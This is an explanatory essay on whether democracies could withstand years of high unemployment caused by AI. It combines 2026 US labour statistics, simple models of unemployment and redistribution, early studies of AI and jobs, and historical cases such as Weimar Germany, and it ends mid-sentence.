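# Could Democracies Live with Lasting High Unemployment from AI, and How Would Governments Respond?

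## What lasting unemployment from AI would mean, and where joblessness stands now

Technological unemployment is joblessness that arises because machines do work that people used to do for pay. People have feared it for at least two centuries. In the early nineteenth century, the Luddites smashed factory machinery in Britain over it. So far the joblessness has passed each time, as workers moved into other industries and output grew. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the fear because current systems take on office and professional tasks as well as routine ones, and because some of the people who build them expect them to do much more. If those developers are right, a large share of a democracy's willing workers might be out of a job for years, and its governments would face elections during that time.

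No country has experienced lasting high unemployment caused by AI, so any conclusions about it rest on theory, on comparisons with joblessness that had other causes, or on early signs from labour markets that still look fairly healthy. Lasting unemployment stays high for years even when the economy grows, whereas most people who lose their jobs in an ordinary recession find work again in the recovery.

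### Who counts as unemployed

The US Census Bureau surveys about 60,000 households each month, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates the official figures from their answers. *The Employment Situation* (BLS, 2026) counts people as unemployed if they had no job in the week of the survey, were available to start one, and had made a specific effort to find one in the previous four weeks. Workers on temporary layoff who expect to be recalled need not have searched. Whether a person receives unemployment benefits makes no difference. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people as a share of the labour force, which includes both the employed and the unemployed.

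In a town of 150 adults where 90 have jobs and 10 are looking for work, the unemployment rate is 10%. If five of the ten give up looking, the rate drops to 5.3% (5 out of 95), though nobody has found work. The employment-to-population ratio, the share of all adults who have a job, stays at 60%. This ratio falls when people lose their jobs and recovers only when people are hired, so it is the better guide to joblessness that lasts long enough for people to stop looking. However, it also falls when a population ages.

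The unemployment rate leaves out many people this way even in good times. In October 2026 the BLS counted 7.1 million unemployed Americans and another 6.0 million who wanted a job but did not meet the definition of unemployed. Only 448,000 of those 6.0 million had stopped looking because they believed there was no work for them; the others had different reasons or could not have started a job. Adding all 6.0 million to both the unemployed and the labour force would raise October's rate from 4.1% to about 7.4%. A further 4.8 million people, who count as employed, were working part time because they could not get full-time hours.

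### The United States in November 2026

In the latest US figures, payrolls shrank by 6,000 when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The labour force had shrunk by 178,000 in a month and was 1 million smaller than a year before.

The 1 million figure is in the published tables, but it is mostly an artefact. Every January the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) re-weights the household survey to match new population estimates, and it does not revise the earlier months. *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (BLS, 2026) reports that the latest change lowered the labour force estimate by 1.4 million people and did not affect the unemployment rate. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, used an experimental BLS series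 that smooths out the break and found that the labour force had grown by 337,000 over the year, down from more than 1 million the year before.

The monthly table in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026) shows participation, the share of adults in the labour force, falling from 62.5% to 61.8% between November 2025 and November 2026, but the re-weighting accounts for roughly 0.4 of those 0.7 points. The employment-to-population ratio was 59.3% in November, the same as in October.

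A month of falling payrolls also means less than it used to. The economist Dean Baker pointed out, in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), that job growth had averaged 47,000 over three months, which by most estimates is enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is close to zero. None of this looks like mass joblessness or a boom. Rainey quotes Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, calling the situation "low hire, low fire", and hourly pay rose 3% over a year in which prices rose 3.7%.

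### Why joblessness can last

"Low hire, low fire" is worth taking seriously, because hiring does as much as firing to set the unemployment rate. Suppose that each month a share *s* of people with jobs lose them, and a share *f* of jobless people find one. If *u* is the unemployment rate, then *s*(1 − *u*) of the labour force moves into unemployment each month and *fu* moves out. The rate settles where the two flows match:

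*s*(1 − *u*) = *fu*, and so *u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*).

With *s* at 1% and *f* at 24%, unemployment settles at 1/25, or 4%, about where the United States is now. If job losses stay the same but *f* drops to 9%, unemployment settles at 10%, because the jobless wait about eleven months on average (1/*f*) for work instead of about four. With *s* at 2% and *f* at 8%, the rate is 20% and the average wait is just over a year.

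The formula also rearranges to *u*/(1 − *u*) = *s*/*f*, so halving the rate of hiring raises unemployment exactly as much as doubling the rate of job loss. Starting from 4%, either change takes unemployment to 7.7%. The fall in hiring would get much less news coverage than the layoffs, because employers would simply be advertising fewer jobs.

In this model, unemployment returns to 4% after a recession only because *f* recovers. If AI kept *f* down by doing work that firms would otherwise have hired people to do, unemployment would settle at the higher rate. The model is crude. It ignores people who enter or leave the labour force, and it assumes that every unemployed person has the same chance of being hired, which overstates the chances of those out of work longest.

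Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, gives October's hiring rate as 3.4% and the layoff rate as 1%, near historic lows. These rates differ from *f* and *s* because both are shares of employment, the hires include people who moved straight from one job to another, and the layoffs leave out people who quit. Still, the same rise in job losses raises unemployment more in a labour market with little hiring and few layoffs than in a busier one with the same unemployment rate. Unemployment is 4% in an economy with *s* at 0.5% and *f* at 12%, and also in one with *s* at 1% and *f* at 24%. Adding half a percentage point to monthly job losses raises it to 7.7% in the first economy and 5.9% in the second.

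### A shock that passes or a demand that stays low

Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude AI models, separates two cases in its economic policy framework. In one, AI causes a temporary shock and the labour market then settles. In the other, the demand for human labour is "significantly and persistently lower". Anthropic says some measures suited to a temporary shock could entrench a link between income and employment that may need to be loosened if the shock lasts. The two cases would probably look much the same in the first year.

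Economists who expect the first case point to several mechanisms. When AI makes a service cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and someone has to produce what they buy. New technology also creates new tasks. And if there are too many workers, wages can fall until it is profitable to hire them again. The historical record also supports these economists. The Insider's *Heavier workloads, not unemployment* argues that technology has wiped out occupations many times but has never produced prolonged, large-scale unemployment. The article also notes that British output and profits grew from about 1790 to 1840 while real wages barely rose. Many economists treat this as a lag between new technology and higher pay, though fifty years is a long time for elected governments to wait for wages to rise.

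The counterargument is that each of these mechanisms assumes people keep some work that machines cannot do as well or as cheaply. If AI becomes a general substitute for labour, machines will meet the extra demand and do the new tasks too. Wages can still adjust, but the wage at which employers would hire people may be lower than the minimum wage, or lower than anyone can live on, and people will then stop working or looking for work. Anthropic cites Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) for a future in which output doubles and wages collapse, and Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) for one of modest productivity growth.

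The two sides mostly agree on how labour markets work. They disagree about how much human work AI will leave, and whether it will take the rest faster than people can move to other jobs. History is a weaker guide here than it seems, because no earlier machine was a general substitute for labour. The harm could instead come as full employment at very low pay, which the unemployment rate would not show.

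### What AI has done to jobs so far

AI has so far had very little effect on total employment. Lorica (2026), in *AI and the Job Market*, wrote in August 2026 that AI was changing work faster than it was changing employment. The Insider adds that the labour share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits, has stayed close to its historical norm of just over 60%, whereas large-scale replacement of workers should push it down.

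The strongest sign that AI may already be affecting jobs comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses individual records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI automates tasks rather than helping people do them, and excluding technology firms did not remove them. An updated version followed in August 2026, and Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) relays press coverage of it that reports similar findings.

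Danish data point the same way and suggest how it happens. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, compared firms that first used AI in 2023 with non-adopters, measuring each firm against the employment path it was already on. By late 2025, adopters had fallen 11% further behind their path than non-adopters had. The whole gap came from reduced hiring at firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. In terms of the formula, AI has so far affected *f* but not *s*. The economists found the effect too small to move Danish employment as a whole, and they attribute only about a quarter of the job losses in exposed industries to AI adoption.

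Fewer jobs for young people in some occupations need not mean more unemployed young people. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in US graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026 and found none compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young workers without degrees. They still found no significant increase when they counted graduates who wanted a job but were not looking, although including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points. This is compatible with the 16% relative decline in the payroll data, which compares one group of occupations with another. A graduate whom no software firm will hire may well be working elsewhere, perhaps for less. But the unemployment findings are evidence against reading the payroll figures as the start of mass joblessness.

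The studies conflict on wages. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, reports a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in heavily exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse, and the Danish economists found no wage response at all. The payroll studies deserve more weight because they follow individual people and firms, whereas figures for whole occupations can shift just because the mix of workers changes.

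Few workers report losing a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers from the summer of 2026 in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. That 3% is fewer than 40 people, and the survey could not count jobs that firms never advertised. Employers are also still seeking workers in fields exposed to AI. Irwin reports that October's rise in job openings came largely from finance and insurance (162,000 more) and professional and business services (108,000 more).

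### Forecasts

The starkest forecasts come from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In May 2025 he predicted that AI could eliminate roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The Insider also reports his warning that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. Counted from the same month, that period ends in spring 2030. By the formula, unemployment would reach 10% if job losses stayed the same and *f* fell from 24% to 9%. Reaching 20% would also require job losses to roughly double. So far unemployment has fallen, from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% a year later.

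His own company, Anthropic, is more guarded. Its June 2026 framework uses unemployment of about 5% and about 10% as planning scenarios and attaches no probability to either. The company writes that it "cannot say how much" displacement to expect.

Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, feared in 2026 that the year's graduates could face their highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu quote him, but their summer figures did not bear him out. On 4 December 2026, Berger expected unemployment to keep edging down into early 2027, with slow job growth, unless tighter monetary policy got in the way. That is a sensible reading of the recent trend, but a sudden advance in AI would break the trend, so the forecast is almost no help in predicting unemployment in 2030.

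### Three things that could survive, or not

Whether a democracy could "live with" lasting unemployment is several questions, which can have different answers. *Government survival* means the party or coalition in office wins re-election. *Democratic survival* means free elections and constitutional rule continue, whoever governs. *Policy tolerance* means voters and parties let high joblessness continue without forcing a change of policy.

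If voters remove a government over unemployment in a free election, the government fails the first test but the country passes the second, because democracy is working as designed. Voters can also replace one government after another and get much the same policy each time, as happened in parts of Europe in the 2010s. A government that wins re-election by paying the jobless generously has survived without policy tolerance, because its voters forced it to change policy even though joblessness persisted.

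## Theories of whether voters and governments would accept it

Most theories about these three outcomes predate worries about AI. They were developed to explain the effects of ordinary recessions, rising inequality, or Europe's long period of high unemployment in the 1980s and 1990s. Applying them to joblessness from AI requires changing some of their premises, which sometimes changes their predictions.

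### Voters punish bad economies

The theory of economic voting concerns the government's survival and not much else. People vote for the government when the economy is doing well and against it when it is doing badly. Lewis-Beck and Stegmaier (2000), in *Economic Determinants of Electoral Outcomes*, reviewed a literature of more than 300 articles and books and concluded that voters generally give the economy more weight than any other issue. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

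1. AI leaves unemployment high for years.
2. Voters judge the economy by unemployment.
3. They hold the government responsible.
4. So they vote the government out.

Voters may not judge the economy by unemployment. Lewis-Beck and Stegmaier list fourteen leading models of the US presidential vote, and none includes the unemployment rate. Nine use growth in national output and three use income. The choice of measure hardly matters while output and employment rise and fall together. But if AI let output grow quickly while jobs disappeared, most of these models would forecast a comfortable win for a government with 15% unemployment. Few people would believe that forecast, but no postwar American election has tested it.

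When models of presidential approval include unemployment, they usually use the change in the rate rather than its level. In Beck's 1991 model, which covers 1953 to 1986, a one-point rise in unemployment lowers the president's approval by about 2.8 points that quarter. Only 84% of any gain or loss in approval carries over to the next quarter, so if unemployment stays at its new, higher level, half of the 2.8-point loss remains after a year and a quarter of it after two. If the model is right, a president who suffered a jump in unemployment early in the term could recover most of the lost approval before the next election. This inference is uncertain because American unemployment always came back down in those decades, so the model was never tested on lasting high unemployment. Also, in Norpoth's similar model from 1985, unemployment had no significant effect.

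Voters may also prefer a particular party when unemployment is high, whoever is in office. Wright's *Unemployment and the Democratic Electoral Advantage* compared county unemployment with votes for US governors and presidents between 1994 and 2010. Higher unemployment raised the Democratic share, most strongly under Republican incumbents but also under Democratic ones. Park and Reeves's *Local Unemployment and Voting for President* (2020) found that rising local unemployment helps Democrats and also hurts whoever is in office. Both effects would then hurt Republicans in power, while for Democrats in power they would work against each other.

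Even if the theory is right, it is little help in predicting what happens after a government loses. An opposition that wins because of unemployment inherits the unemployment, and by the same reasoning should lose the next election.

### The deciding voter and the tax rate

Voters can also demand a share of the income that machines generate. *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) set out the standard model of how voters choose the level of redistribution. In the model, everyone pays the same tax rate on earnings, the government distributes the revenue in equal payments, and voters set the rate by majority. People with lower incomes want higher rates. The voter with the median income therefore decides, because that voter and everyone richer would reject a higher rate, while that voter and everyone poorer would reject a lower one.

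A simplified version shows how this works. Let *y* be the deciding voter's income, *M* the mean income and *t* the tax rate. The voter keeps (1 − *t*)*y* and receives an equal share of the revenue, *tM*, minus a loss that arises because taxes discourage work. Suppose that loss is (*t*²/2)*M*, which is small at low rates and grows quickly. The voter's net income is

(1 − *t*)*y* + *tM* − (*t*²/2)*M*.

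A small increase in *t* changes this by −*y* + *M* − *tM* per unit of tax. The voter wants the rate to rise until that expression reaches zero, which gives

*t* = 1 − *y*/*M*.

With a median income of 60 and a mean of 80, the deciding voter wants a tax rate of 25%. If AI makes the owners of machines much richer, so that the mean rises to 90 while the median falls to 57, the preferred rate goes up to 37%. The equal payment to each person increases from 17.5 to about 27. After tax and the payment, the deciding voter has about 63, slightly more than the earlier 62.5, despite earning less. A person with no other income would live on about 27.

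The deciding voter, who has the middle income, would still have a job at 20% unemployment. If 100 voters are ranked by income with the 20 jobless at the bottom, the middle voter is roughly the 30th poorest of the 80 who work. The jobless get a payment because that voter wants one too. In Meltzer and Richard's full model, the majority chooses the tax rate that raises the most money only if the deciding voter does not work.

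This is less clear when all adults are counted. About 61.8% of American adults were in the labour force in November 2026, so 20% unemployment would leave only about 49% of adults with a job. But roughly three-quarters of the others would be outside the labour force. Many of them would be retired, studying or looking after a family, and living on pensions, savings or a partner's pay. Meltzer and Richard expected pensioners to vote for taxes on wages, but pensioners might not vote for generous support for jobless 30-year-olds.

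The model's biggest weakness for this purpose is that it has no capital, so all income comes from work. The example above adds machine owners whose income raises the mean, and assumes they are as easy to tax as anyone else. Real capital is harder to tax than wages, and some voters own it. Meltzer and Richard noted that a retired person with property has reason to support taxes on wages and oppose taxes on property.

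The evidence also contradicts the median voter model's most relevant prediction here, that redistribution grows when inequality does. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* reports little support for it in data from US states between 1979 and 1991, and Luo (2021), in *Inequality and the size of US state government*, also rejects it using state data. However, *On the Size of US Government* presents a version of the model, fitted to the postwar United States, that comes quite close to the actual size of government transfers. But matching one country's total is easier than predicting what happens when inequality changes.

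High unemployment could leave no deciding voter. In *Voting for Jobs*, Saint-Paul shows that the unemployed may prefer either high or low public spending to a moderate amount. There may then be no policy that a majority prefers to every alternative, and the outcome could depend on who controls the order of the votes.

### Insurance for people who still have jobs

Employed people may support benefits for the jobless because they could become jobless themselves. Moene and Wallerstein, in *Inequality, Social Insurance, and Redistribution*, put this in terms of the two rates that set the unemployment rate, the monthly chance *s* of losing a job and the chance *f* of finding one. A self-interested worker who has a job today cares about life on benefits with a weight of

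*s* / (*s* + *f* + *r*),

where *r* measures how much the worker discounts the future. Everything else goes to life in work. For a very patient worker *r* is close to zero, and the weight is simply the unemployment rate.

*Inequality, Labor Market Segmentation, and Preferences for Redistribution* (Alt and Iversen, 2016) has an even simpler model. Under a standard assumption about risk aversion, the tax rate a voter wants for benefits equals that voter's risk of falling into poverty in the next period.

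How much AI increases workers' support for better unemployment benefits depends heavily on how far ahead they look. A collapse in hiring gives workers a reason to want better benefits only if they consider how long it would take to find another job. Those who think only about the next few months care about the chance of being laid off, which a collapse in hiring does not change. So far AI seems to have reduced hiring without raising layoffs. If that continues, unemployment could rise a good deal before most people with jobs felt any need for more insurance.

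The tax rate voters choose also depends on who bears the risk. Suppose the average risk of losing one's income is 10%. If everyone shares it equally, everyone wants a tax rate of 10%. Now suppose one worker in five faces five times the risk of the others. The average can stay at 10% if the exposed fifth face a risk of about 28% and everyone else faces 5.6%. Since the less exposed workers are the majority, the tax rate falls to 5.6%, little more than half its previous level, even though the average risk is the same.

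Alt and Iversen analyzed survey responses from 58,315 people in 14 rich countries. People with above-average incomes were less supportive of the government reducing income differences where the gap in unemployment risk between low-income and high-income groups was wider. The national unemployment rate made no detectable difference. The survey question was about rich and poor in general, so this is only indirect evidence about support for unemployment benefits, but it suggests that high unemployment alone will not make people more generous.

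Moene and Wallerstein also argue, against Meltzer and Richard, that inequality can reduce support for benefits. When inequality lowers an ordinary worker's pay, that worker gains more from redistribution but has less money to spend on insurance. If benefits go mostly to people in work, the first effect is stronger and support rises. If they go only to people without earnings, the second is stronger and support falls. In 18 rich countries between 1980 and 1995, spending on insurance against lost income was lower where pay was more unequal. So a payment that employed people also receive should be easier to pass than one for the jobless alone, though it divides the money among more people and may leave the jobless no better off.

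AI might produce more support for social insurance than past job losses did. Factory closures hit particular towns and trades, whereas AI can do the work of accountants and lawyers, who have above-average incomes and tend to vote. If they began to fear for their own jobs, they would have a personal reason to support social insurance that they lacked before. The early payroll data do not fit this pattern, since the losses fell on young workers and spared experienced staff.

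### Insiders and outsiders

Europe has seen this pattern, in which people with jobs keep them and newcomers cannot get in. Rueda (2005), in *Insider–Outsider Politics in Industrialized Democracies*, distinguishes insiders, who have highly protected jobs, from outsiders, who are unemployed or in badly paid, insecure work. Insiders want to keep their protection, while outsiders want decent jobs and expect strict rules against dismissal to make firms slower to hire.

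Rueda argues that left-wing parties favor insiders because insiders are their traditional base and outsiders are less active in politics. Rueda therefore expects a left-wing government to strengthen job protection but spend no more than a conservative one on benefits or training, since insiders would pay the taxes and might then face competition for their jobs from people willing to work for less. Conservative governments also dislike that spending. In a 1996 survey of western Europe, insiders were much less willing than outsiders to pay more tax to create jobs, and their answers resembled those of managers and business owners.

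If Rueda is right, high unemployment can last because neither large party gains by ending it. In *On the Political Economy of Labour Market Flexibility*, Saint-Paul tries to explain a similar puzzle, why the large European countries spent little on reducing their very high unemployment. He argues that the employed majority blocks any reform that would make its own jobs less secure, but will accept a two-tier system in which new hires get less protection. An AI version might be a law that stops firms from replacing their current staff with AI but doesn't require them to hire anyone new.

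The premise most open to challenge is that outsiders do not matter electorally. Buergisser and Kurer (2019), in *Insider Outsider Representation and Social Democratic Labor Market Policy*, found that labour market reforms favoured outsiders more where people in atypical jobs made up a larger part of the left's voters. *Inert and Insignificant?* reports that in some countries outsiders have caught up with insiders in electoral relevance. Rueda's result therefore depends on outsiders' share of a party's potential voters. A party can ignore them at 8%, but probably not at 25%. Insiders might also stop feeling safe, since a law against dismissal gives little protection if a rival that runs on AI drives their employer into bankruptcy.

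### Concessions under threat

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe a conflict between a rich elite that wants to keep its income and a poorer majority that can sometimes threaten to revolt. In their simplest model, the majority gains from revolt when the elite's share of national income is larger than the share that the fighting would destroy. If the elite takes 40% and a revolution would destroy 30%, the elite has to make concessions. When the danger is temporary, promises of money are not enough, because the elite can break them once the threat passes. Giving people the vote makes the promise credible, which is how Acemoglu and Robinson explain why nineteenth-century elites extended the franchise.

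In a country that is already a democracy, the majority can vote for redistribution, and the elite may back a coup if it would lose more from the taxes than from the coup. AI could increase this danger by giving the owners of machines a larger share of income, because the majority would then gain more from redistribution and the elite would lose more.

It is doubtful that unemployed people could threaten a government. They cannot strike, they have no workplace in which to organise, and AI may make policing cheaper. Saint-Paul, in *The political consequences of unemployment*, gives a reason to expect trouble from people who still have jobs. At full employment, firms that become more productive have to raise wages to attract staff. When many people are out of work, firms can hire without raising wages, so the market no longer passes productivity gains on to existing employees. Those employees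 then have more to gain from political action, such as demonstrations for a higher minimum wage. This applies only to action across a whole economy, since strikes at a single firm become rarer when unemployment is high and the firm can replace the strikers.

The argument assumes that higher productivity still leads firms to want more workers, which AI could change, and Saint-Paul calls the evidence in the paper quite weak. But lasting joblessness might have an odd advantage in Acemoglu and Robinson's framework. A permanent threat of revolution makes the elite's promises easier to believe, since breaking them could set off a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson used this idea in a 2000 paper to explain why imperial Germany, with its strong labour movement, got a welfare state before democracy.

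### Why business might prefer some unemployment

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites want to keep their money. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki argued in *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943) that business leaders have other motives too. He thought governments could bring about full employment by borrowing and spending, and that this would raise profits, so he asked why business opposed it.

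Kalecki thought business leaders opposed government job creation partly because they would lose their hold over policy. When jobs depend on private investment, a government has to avoid anything that shakes business confidence, but a government that can create jobs itself does not. He also thought business leaders disliked what the money would be spent on, above all subsidies for ordinary people's consumption, which offended the principle that people without private means should earn their living. Under lasting full employment, the threat of dismissal would also stop working. Workers would strike more and bosses would lose authority, and Kalecki believed business leaders valued discipline more than profit.

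Kalecki expected that voters would not accept lasting mass unemployment, so governments would increase spending to end slumps. Business would then press them to stop before the boom went too far. He pointed to the United States in 1937–38, when the government cut its deficit sharply, the economy slumped and the government increased spending again. He named Nazi Germany as an exception because big business there had not opposed full employment through public spending.

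Widespread, capable AI undermines two of Kalecki's premises. Government spending creates jobs only if firms meet the extra demand by hiring people, and the threat of dismissal matters only to employers who need staff. Firms that can buy machines instead have little reason to want a pool of unemployed workers, and some of them would lose customers. Two of his other arguments hold up better. One concerns business confidence, since a government that relies on a few AI companies for investment has a reason to be careful about taxing them. The other concerns the dislike of paying people who do not work, which any basic income scheme would have to overcome.

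### If the state no longer needs its workers

The theories above assume that most people's work remains valuable. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, by Korinek, describes what could change if it did not. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and labour was plentiful, so wages stayed near subsistence. Industry made labour the scarce input, and output in the advanced countries has since grown about twentyfold, and wages have risen with it. Machines that could do everything people do would end that scarcity, because firms could build them without limit.

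*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares advanced AI to oil. Some governments that live on oil revenue have neglected their citizens because they can fund themselves without a skilled or contented population, and a government that lived on AI revenue might do the same. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, people could lose influence gradually without anyone seizing power.

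The argument rests on three disputable premises: governments treat people well largely because they need them, AI will end that need, and voting will not be enough to make governments keep treating people well.

Pensioners are a counterexample to the first. Most do not work, but politicians in rich democracies court them because they vote. A defender of the argument can reply that pensioners won their rights while they were working, in countries whose economies depended on labour. The comparison with oil is also open to doubt. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one after oil made it rich. Political scientists still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that it does, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, found in 2011 that it generally does not.

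The second premise depends heavily on how far automation goes. Workers in the United States still receive a little over 60% of national income. If a fifth of them lost their jobs, and output and everyone else's pay stayed the same, workers would still receive nearly half, too large a share for any government to treat them as surplus. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) presents a model in which AI lowers the wages of the workers it competes with, but those workers move to other tasks, and the pay of people such as nurses and teachers keeps up with national income. The loss of leverage is a serious worry if AI does nearly all the work, but it explains much less about a world with 20% unemployment.

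AI might weaken voters' power before it causes high unemployment. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and given the technology sector a stronger interest in capturing its regulators. Companies can do that while most people still have jobs. Citizens would keep their votes, but fewer decisions would depend on them, and democracy would fail more slowly and less visibly than in a coup.

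### What each theory implies

If unemployment stayed between 10% and 20% for years, the theories would imply the following.

| Theory | Government in office | Democracy | Would voters and parties let it continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic voting | Loses, though the penalty may fade once unemployment stops rising | Survives | No clear answer |
| Deciding voter | Survives if it taxes and pays out as the middle voter wants | Survives | No, they demand more redistribution |
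| Insurance | Safe while most workers feel safe | No clear answer | Yes, while a minority bears the risk |
| Insiders and outsiders | Survives by protecting existing jobs | No clear answer | Yes, until outsiders are too numerous to ignore |
| Concessions under threat | No clear answer | At risk if redistribution costs the elite more than a coup | No, if people can organise |
| Business resistance | Survives by acting in slumps | Usually survives | They accept some unemployment, but not a deep slump |
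| Lost leverage | Depends less on its citizens | Erodes slowly if AI replaces most work | Yes, once AI pays most of the bills |

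## Countries that lived with mass unemployment for years

Several democracies have had unemployment high enough, for long enough, to test these theories at least roughly. The main cases are Germany, the United States, Britain and Sweden in the 1930s, Britain again in the 1980s, Spain and Greece after the 2008 financial crisis, and South Africa since the 1990s. AI played no part in any of them. In six of the eight cases, the government in office when unemployment rose sharply lost power within about four years, but democracy collapsed only in Germany.

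Germany's 44% unemployment in 1932 and Spain's 26% in 2013 do not measure the same thing, because governments in the 1930s did not yet survey households about work. The standard series for the period, reproduced in Eichengreen and Hatton's *Interwar Unemployment in International Perspective* (1988), cover mainly industrial workers and leave out most farmers, servants and officials, who lost their jobs less often. Sweden's series comes from trade unions' benefit records and Britain's from the national insurance scheme. Over 1930–38, Swedish unemployment averaged 16.8% on the industrial series but 5.6% on an estimate for the whole workforce, and German unemployment averaged 21.8% and 8.8%. Eichengreen and Hatton think the whole-workforce figures are too low, because these estimates miss people with too little to do on family farms and workers on temporary layoff.

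Better estimates covering all workers exist for Britain and the United States. Hatton and Thomas (2012), in *Labour Markets in Recession and Recovery*, put peak unemployment at 17% in Britain and 23% in the United States, or 25% there if people on government relief projects count as unemployed. The later figures in the table are official, and the 2020 pandemic is included for contrast.

| Case | Peak unemployment | How long it stayed high | Government in office | Democracy | Support for the jobless |
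|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1930s | 44% in industry (1932) | Over 20% in industry, 1930–34 | Coalition fell in 1930; cabinets ruling by decree followed | Ended in 1933 | Insurance and local relief, cut by decree |
| United States, 1930s | 38% outside farming, 25% of all workers (1933) | Over 20% outside farming, 1931–38 | Lost in 1932; successor won in 1936 and 1940 | Survived | Work relief; unemployment insurance from 1935 |
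| Britain, 1920s–30s | 22% of insured workers, 17% of all workers (1932) | About 10% or more of insured workers, 1921–39 | Collapsed in 1931; successor won in 1931 and 1935 | Survived | National insurance, then means-tested payments |
| Sweden, 1920s–30s | 27% of union members (1921), 23% (1933) | Over 10% of union members, 1921–38 | Lost in 1932; successors governed almost unbroken until 1976 | Survived | Public works at normal wages; subsidised insurance |
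| Britain, 1980s | 11.9% (1984) | Over 10%, 1982–87 | Won in 1983 and 1987 | Survived | Flat-rate benefits, training schemes, disability benefits |
| Spain, after 2008 | 26% (2013) | Over 20%, 2011–15 | Lost in 2011; successor lost its majority in 2015 | Survived | Insurance for up to two years, then small allowances |
| Greece, after 2008 | 27.5% (2013) | Over 20%, 2012–17 | Lost in 2012, 2015 and 2019 | Survived | Flat benefit for up to a year; minimum income from 2017 |
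| South Africa, since the 1990s | 35.3% (late 2021) | Over 20% since at least 2000 | Won every election until 2024, then led a coalition | Survived | Grants for children and the old; a small grant for jobless adults from 2020 |
| United States, 2020 | 14.8% (April 2020) | Over 10% for four months | Lost in November 2020 | Survived an attempt to overturn the election | Cash payments and greatly increased benefits |

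### Germany

Industrial unemployment in Germany rose from 8.6% in 1928 to 43.8% in 1932. A coalition led by the Social Democrats broke up in March 1930 over how to pay for unemployment insurance. Heinrich Brüning, the next chancellor, cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. The Nazi vote went from under 3% in 1928 to 18% in September 1930 and 37% in July 1932. The party never won a majority in a free election. Conservative politicians who thought they could control Hitler urged President Hindenburg to make him chancellor, and Hindenburg did so in January 1933. By that summer Germany was a one-party dictatorship.

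*Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) estimated how different groups in Germany voted by combining local results with data on who lived in each place. People who were out of work, or likely to be soon, leaned towards the Communists and, in Protestant areas, to a lesser extent the Social Democrats. The Nazis did best among people whom the slump had hurt but who were at little risk of unemployment, such as shopkeepers, self-employed professionals, domestic servants and relatives helping in a family business. There are no individual ballots to check this against, and King and colleagues acknowledge considerable uncertainty. If the estimates are right, the group to watch in a period of mass joblessness may be people who still have work but are getting poorer.

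Government policy probably made things worse. Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021), in *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, compared about a thousand districts and a hundred cities over the four elections from 1930 to 1933. The Nazis gained more where Brüning's tax rises and spending cuts hit harder, even after allowing for local unemployment, wages and output. The same was true of neighbouring districts on either side of a state border, which had similar economies but different state budgets. Where health spending fell further, more people died and the Nazis did better. But austerity alone cannot explain the party's first breakthrough, since the Nazis won 18% of the vote only two months after Brüning issued his first decree in July 1930.

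### Three democracies that held

Unemployment in the United States was nearly as bad. Voters threw out Herbert Hoover in 1932, as the theory of economic voting predicts. In 1936 they gave Franklin Roosevelt 61% of the vote, when about a quarter of nonfarm workers were still unemployed in the series that Eichengreen and Hatton use. That rate had fallen from 38% in three years, so the landslide fits models in which voters react more to changes in unemployment than to its level. When the rate jumped again in 1938, the Democrats lost more than 70 seats in the House of Representatives, though they had other troubles that year.

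Britain had high unemployment for years before the slump, with about a tenth or more of insured workers out of work in every year from 1921. A Labour government took office in 1929 and collapsed in August 1931, when its ministers could not agree to cut unemployment benefit by 10%. The mostly Conservative National Government that replaced it made the cut, introduced a means test that the jobless hated, and won enormous majorities in 1931 and 1935. The British Union of Fascists never won a seat in Parliament. Unlike America, Britain already had national unemployment insurance. Hatton and Thomas report that its coverage rose from 24% of the labour force in 1920 to 63% in 1921, and that in the 1920s it paid men a little under half the average wage. They also think the insurance may have prolonged unemployment, because unions that knew their members would get benefits had less reason to accept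 lower pay.

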